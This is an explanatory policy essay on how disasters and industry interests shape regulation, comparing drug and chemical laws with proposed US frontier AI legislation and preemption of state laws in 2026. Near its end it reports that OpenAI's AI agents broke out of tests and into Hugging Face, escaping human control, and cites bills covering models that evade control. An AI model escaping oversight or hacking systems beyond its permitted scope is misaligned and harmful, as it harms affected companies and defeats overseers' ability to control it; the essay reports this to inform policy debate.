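Punitive damages could also make it harder to learn from near misses. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July breach voluntarily, and a developer facing billions in punitive damages would be less likely to disclose one. A legislature could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly. It could instead keep their reports out of court, but victims would then find it harder to prove their cases.

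Trout suggests that the government instead charge developers a premium for the disasters that no insurer will cover and spend the money on safety. This premium, in effect a tax on risk, would not depend on a smaller accident happening first or on a developer disclosing one, but officials would have to estimate the same unknown probability of catastrophe that Weil leaves to the jury.

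## When governments act, and who supports them

Under Weil's proposal, a court can punish a developer for risking a catastrophe only after a smaller accident has happened. Many people think legislatures, too, pass strong safety laws only after a disaster. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars of regulation often say this. In the "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes elected officials to act. If that is right, people who want strong rules for frontier AI can achieve little until there is a disaster.

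### Laws with and without a disaster

The laws described so far give the claim only partial support.

| Law | Disaster shortly before | Earlier preparation |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | A poisonous elixir killed more than 100 people in 1937 | A bill before the Senate since 1933 |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies abroad | Senate hearings since 1959 |
| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Bhopal, 1984 | State right-to-know laws, such as New Jersey's of 1983 |
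| Orphan Drug Act, 1983 | None | House hearings since 1980 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | None, though scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 | Research since 1974 and a convention in 1985 |
| REACH, 2006 | None | An official review from 1998 and a white paper in 2001 |

All six laws took years of preparation, but only three followed a disaster. These are famous laws, though, and a fair test would also count the disasters that led to nothing lasting. In 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The EPA didn't tighten its rules on chemical accidents until January 2017, and it withdrew most of the changes in 2019 under a new administration.

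The Orphan Drug Act is a weak counterexample because it mostly offered companies money, so no industry had much reason to fight it. Patients' families campaigned for the act, and the star of a television drama that had featured their cause testified before Congress. REACH is a stronger counterexample because it imposed billions of euros in costs on a large, well-organized industry. Even so, the law took eight years, and mad cow disease and other food scares had damaged Europeans' trust in their regulators during the 1990s. Governments can therefore act without a disaster, but a disaster can greatly speed up a law that a powerful industry opposes.

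### The bill that was waiting in 1937

The Senate held its first hearings on a new drug law in December 1933, nearly four years before the elixir killed anyone. The FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* describes the agency's exhibit of products that the 1906 law had failed to stop. It included Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that blinded women, and Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. A reporter called the exhibit the American Chamber of Horrors. Congress still did not pass the bill, and *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* documents a five-year struggle over it between interest groups.

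Earlier injuries had not been enough to change the law. The elixir killed many people within weeks, including a large number of children, and the cause was clear. It also exposed the gap in the law. The FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal case.

The deaths changed the bill as well as speeding it up. Earlier versions dealt mostly with labels, advertising, cosmetics and factory inspections. The requirement to show that a new drug was safe before selling it entered the bill only after the disaster. The bill's supporters could add this quickly because they already had a sponsor, a text Congress had argued over for years, and an agency that knew where the old law failed.

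Without that preparation, Congress wrote a vague steamboat law in 1838, within three months of the *Moselle* explosion. It acted even faster in 1852, but by then it had 14 years of experience with the first law's defects, and it wrote a much better one. For AI, this suggests that it is most useful to settle definitions, test methods and an agency's powers before the public is paying attention. Preparation can't guarantee that a bill will pass, but it has a large effect on the content of any bill that does.

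### Why companies ask for rules

Companies sometimes support a rule that restricts them because it restricts their rivals more. In the worked example, a careful firm lost 20 to a competitor that skipped the test, and requiring both firms to test removed that loss. Law and Libecap find in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* that some producers backed the 1906 food and drug law to gain an advantage over competitors. Distillers of straight whiskey, for example, wanted rules against cheaper blends.

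Regulation can also reassure buyers. Several European countries banned American pork in the 1880s because of a parasite, which gave American meatpackers good reason to want federal inspectors. DuPont also stood to gain from the limits on CFCs that it supported, since it could sell substitutes only if governments restricted the old product.

A third reason, and the most important one in the current debate over AI, is that a single national rule can replace many state ones. Suppose three states each require a different audit that costs a developer 4. The developer pays 12 in total, so it would save 2 if a federal audit costing 10 replaced all three, even if the federal audit was much stricter than any state's. But it would save 11 if the federal audit cost only 1. A company's support for a national law is therefore very weak evidence that the law is strong or that it is weak.

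Anthropic has confirmed that it gave lawmakers a draft AI safety bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would override some state AI laws. It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results.

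Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had been advocating them to federal and state lawmakers since June. Both could be right, because the draft would make outside evaluation a legal duty, which it currently is not in most of the country, but would also limit what officials could do in response to a bad result.

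### A bargain over state chemical laws

Preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same matter, was central to the 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The 1976 act generally displaced a state's restrictions on a chemical only once the EPA had regulated it. The agency hardly ever did, so California, Washington, Maine and other states wrote their own rules. Manufacturers wanted uniform rules, while health and environmental groups wanted a stronger EPA, so each side had something to trade. The House passed the compromise 403 to 12.

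| Stage of the EPA's work on a chemical | What states can do |
|---|---|
| Before a formal risk evaluation | Restrict the chemical as they like |
| During the evaluation of a high-priority chemical | Impose no new restrictions until the EPA finishes or misses its deadline, at most about three and a half years later |
| After the EPA restricts the chemical or finds no unreasonable risk | Impose no restrictions on the uses and risks the EPA considered, unless it grants a waiver |
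| At any stage | Require companies to report and disclose information, and keep restrictions imposed before April 22, 2016 |

This bargain is clever because it gives manufacturers that want uniform rules a reason to want the EPA to finish its work. States lose power over one chemical at a time, and only when the EPA does some work on that chemical. If the agency misses its deadline, the states get their power back.

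Its main weakness is the pause, which can leave people unprotected for years while the EPA studies a chemical that a state was ready to restrict. An EPA finding that a chemical is safe also blocks state restrictions without adding a federal one. But the EPA has finished so few rules that states still control most chemicals. If Congress had overridden all state restrictions when it passed the law, many chemicals would have had no state or federal rule.

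### How rules weaken after they pass

Law and Libecap find that the producers who wanted the 1906 law gained little from it, because they could not control the courts or the agency that enforced it. In 1911 the Supreme Court weakened the law by ruling that its ban on false labels covered a medicine's ingredients but not false claims that it cured a disease. A year later Congress banned false and fraudulent claims, but this meant that the government had to prove the seller intended to cheat. That requirement allowed Banbar, the worthless diabetes remedy in the FDA's exhibit, to stay on sale.

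A shortage of staff can weaken a law even if its text stays the same. Under the 2016 chemicals law, the EPA usually has 90 days to decide on a new chemical. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had met that deadline less than a tenth of the time. A late review of a new chemical makes the company wait, while a late review of an old one leaves the public exposed because the product stays on sale.

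New appointees can also reverse a rule, though courts may stop them. In 1977 the Carter administration ordered carmakers to install air bags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration canceled the order in 1981, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that officials had not given an adequate reason.

Executive orders are easier to undo, because a new president can revoke them at once. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which made developers report test results, lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A future president could also revoke Executive Order 14409.

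### From Sacramento to Washington

California's SB 1047 applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million. Since a model had to exceed both thresholds, cheaper computing would gradually have exempted developers from the law. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of training with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing partly that smaller, specialized models outside its scope could be just as dangerous. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it. Across the states, the Center for Strategic and International Studies finds that the most demanding bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law.

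Opponents of state rules then turned to Washington. A budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump tried to discourage such laws by executive order. He set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more than before.

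Only Congress could replace the state laws with a national standard, and members have since put forward several plans.

| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on state laws | Who would check developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | Displaces laws on AI development for three years | Outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
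| Senate negotiations, September | Overrides state AI laws | Still in dispute |
| SAFE AI Act, outline, November | Sets a minimum that states can exceed | Outside evaluators |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft left states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new national standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turned the current floor for state laws into a ceiling.

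The two sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier parts of the draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill is meant to displace the same three state laws. The bill would replace them with rules that are stronger in some respects. For example, a developer would have to report any loss of control or theft of a model's weights, apparently even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law generally requires a report only when there is actual harm. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

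The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, which puts the burden of proof on the government, as in American chemicals law. That burden would help a developer whose model officials had blocked for political reasons, but it would be hard to meet if the danger was new and the developer held most of the evidence. These orders would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of such a risk.

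*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the new federal office.

None of these plans is close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Stan reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

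Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a new law will probably need support from both parties. Democratic control doesn't settle the argument over preemption, since one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors is a Democrat.

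### One national rule or several state ones

The case for a national rule is strong in principle. The harms would cross state lines, and federal agencies have the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Uniform rules would also save developers from writing several versions of the same report. Without a national rule, California's legislature in effect makes policy for people in 49 other states who can't vote for it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports the sponsors' argument that a lasting policy has to be bipartisan, which is easier to achieve in Congress than in a state that one party dominates.

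Supporters of state laws answer that several states have acted while Congress has not produced a national rule. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for binding national standards that states could exceed, and warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The SAFE AI Act outline also proposes national standards that states could exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

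State experiments can also show how well a procedure works, such as whether auditors find problems that the developer missed, or whether a 72-hour deadline produces useful reports. But comparing accidents in Illinois with accidents in Texas would not show whether audits made a model safer, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells the same one everywhere. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so if Congress displaced them in 2027, it would have to design a national audit system without learning anything from the first one.

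The duplication is also modest so far, because the three frontier laws share most of their definitions. It would become a serious burden if twenty states each required their own tests.

The 2016 chemicals bargain suggests a way to reduce the risk of preempting state law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new office in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. If Congress failed to fund the office, or the Secretary appointed someone who opposed its work, those rules might come late or require very little. Congress could let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect, and restore the state duty if the federal office stops enforcing. Developers would then have a reason to lobby for a properly staffed office.

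### Whether a near miss is enough

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reported that some researchers saw the breach as a "warning shot". The FRONTIER Act came out two days after the news, but its sponsors had published most of the ideas in June, so the proposal was largely ready beforehand, as the drug bill was in 1937.

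The effect on politicians since then is easier to see. House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. In September senators from both parties also sent questions to OpenAI (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)), and Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. Jacobs cited models that break out of tests and hack other companies when she released the outline of the SAFE AI Act.

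By early December, four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had not passed a law. It is too soon to call the warning a failure. The 1962 drug amendments became law within three months of the first big American news story about thalidomide, but the 1938 law came about eight months after the elixir, and the law that followed Bhopal took nearly two years.

There are better reasons to doubt that these incidents will have the same force. Nobody died, and the victims were companies rather than families who could testify about a child. Three Mile Island also caused no proven deaths, yet it led nuclear plant owners to inspect one another. But that accident destroyed a reactor, while the Hugging Face breach cost OpenAI much less, and some customers may have taken the breach as proof of how capable the model was.

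Lawmakers also tend to guard against the kind of accident they have just seen. A law prompted by the breach would probably require more secure test environments and faster reporting. Those measures would be useful but would do little to stop someone from using a released model to design a virus.

Is it reasonable, then, to wait for a worse accident? Waiting has a real benefit, because lawmakers who know what went wrong can write a better rule. Suppose that benefit is worth 60. Suppose also that the first serious accident would do damage of 100 if society could recover from it and 10,000 if it could not, and that acting now would halve the chance of either. If p is the chance that the accident is irreversible, acting now is better when

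½ × [100 × (1 − p) + 10,000 × p] > 60.

If every accident is recoverable, the left side is 50 and waiting is the better choice. But acting now is better once p is above about 0.2 percent. If p is 5 percent, acting now prevents expected damage of almost 300.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why waiting for a disaster may have been tolerable for drugs but may not be for frontier AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues that the country cannot wait until Americans are harmed, and the calculation supports this even if an irreversible accident is quite unlikely.

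However, the calculation assumes that early rules would make the irreversible accident less likely. If they prevented only ordinary accidents, acting now would be worth less than 50, and waiting would again look better. Opponents of early rules can reasonably ask how a regulator would reduce a danger that nobody can yet measure. Better protection against theft and closer monitoring of AI agents are among the few measures that plausibly reduce both kinds of risk now. For other measures, lawmakers could prepare a bill and pass it after a warning, but this works only if a warning comes early enough for Congress to act and people outside the company can see it.
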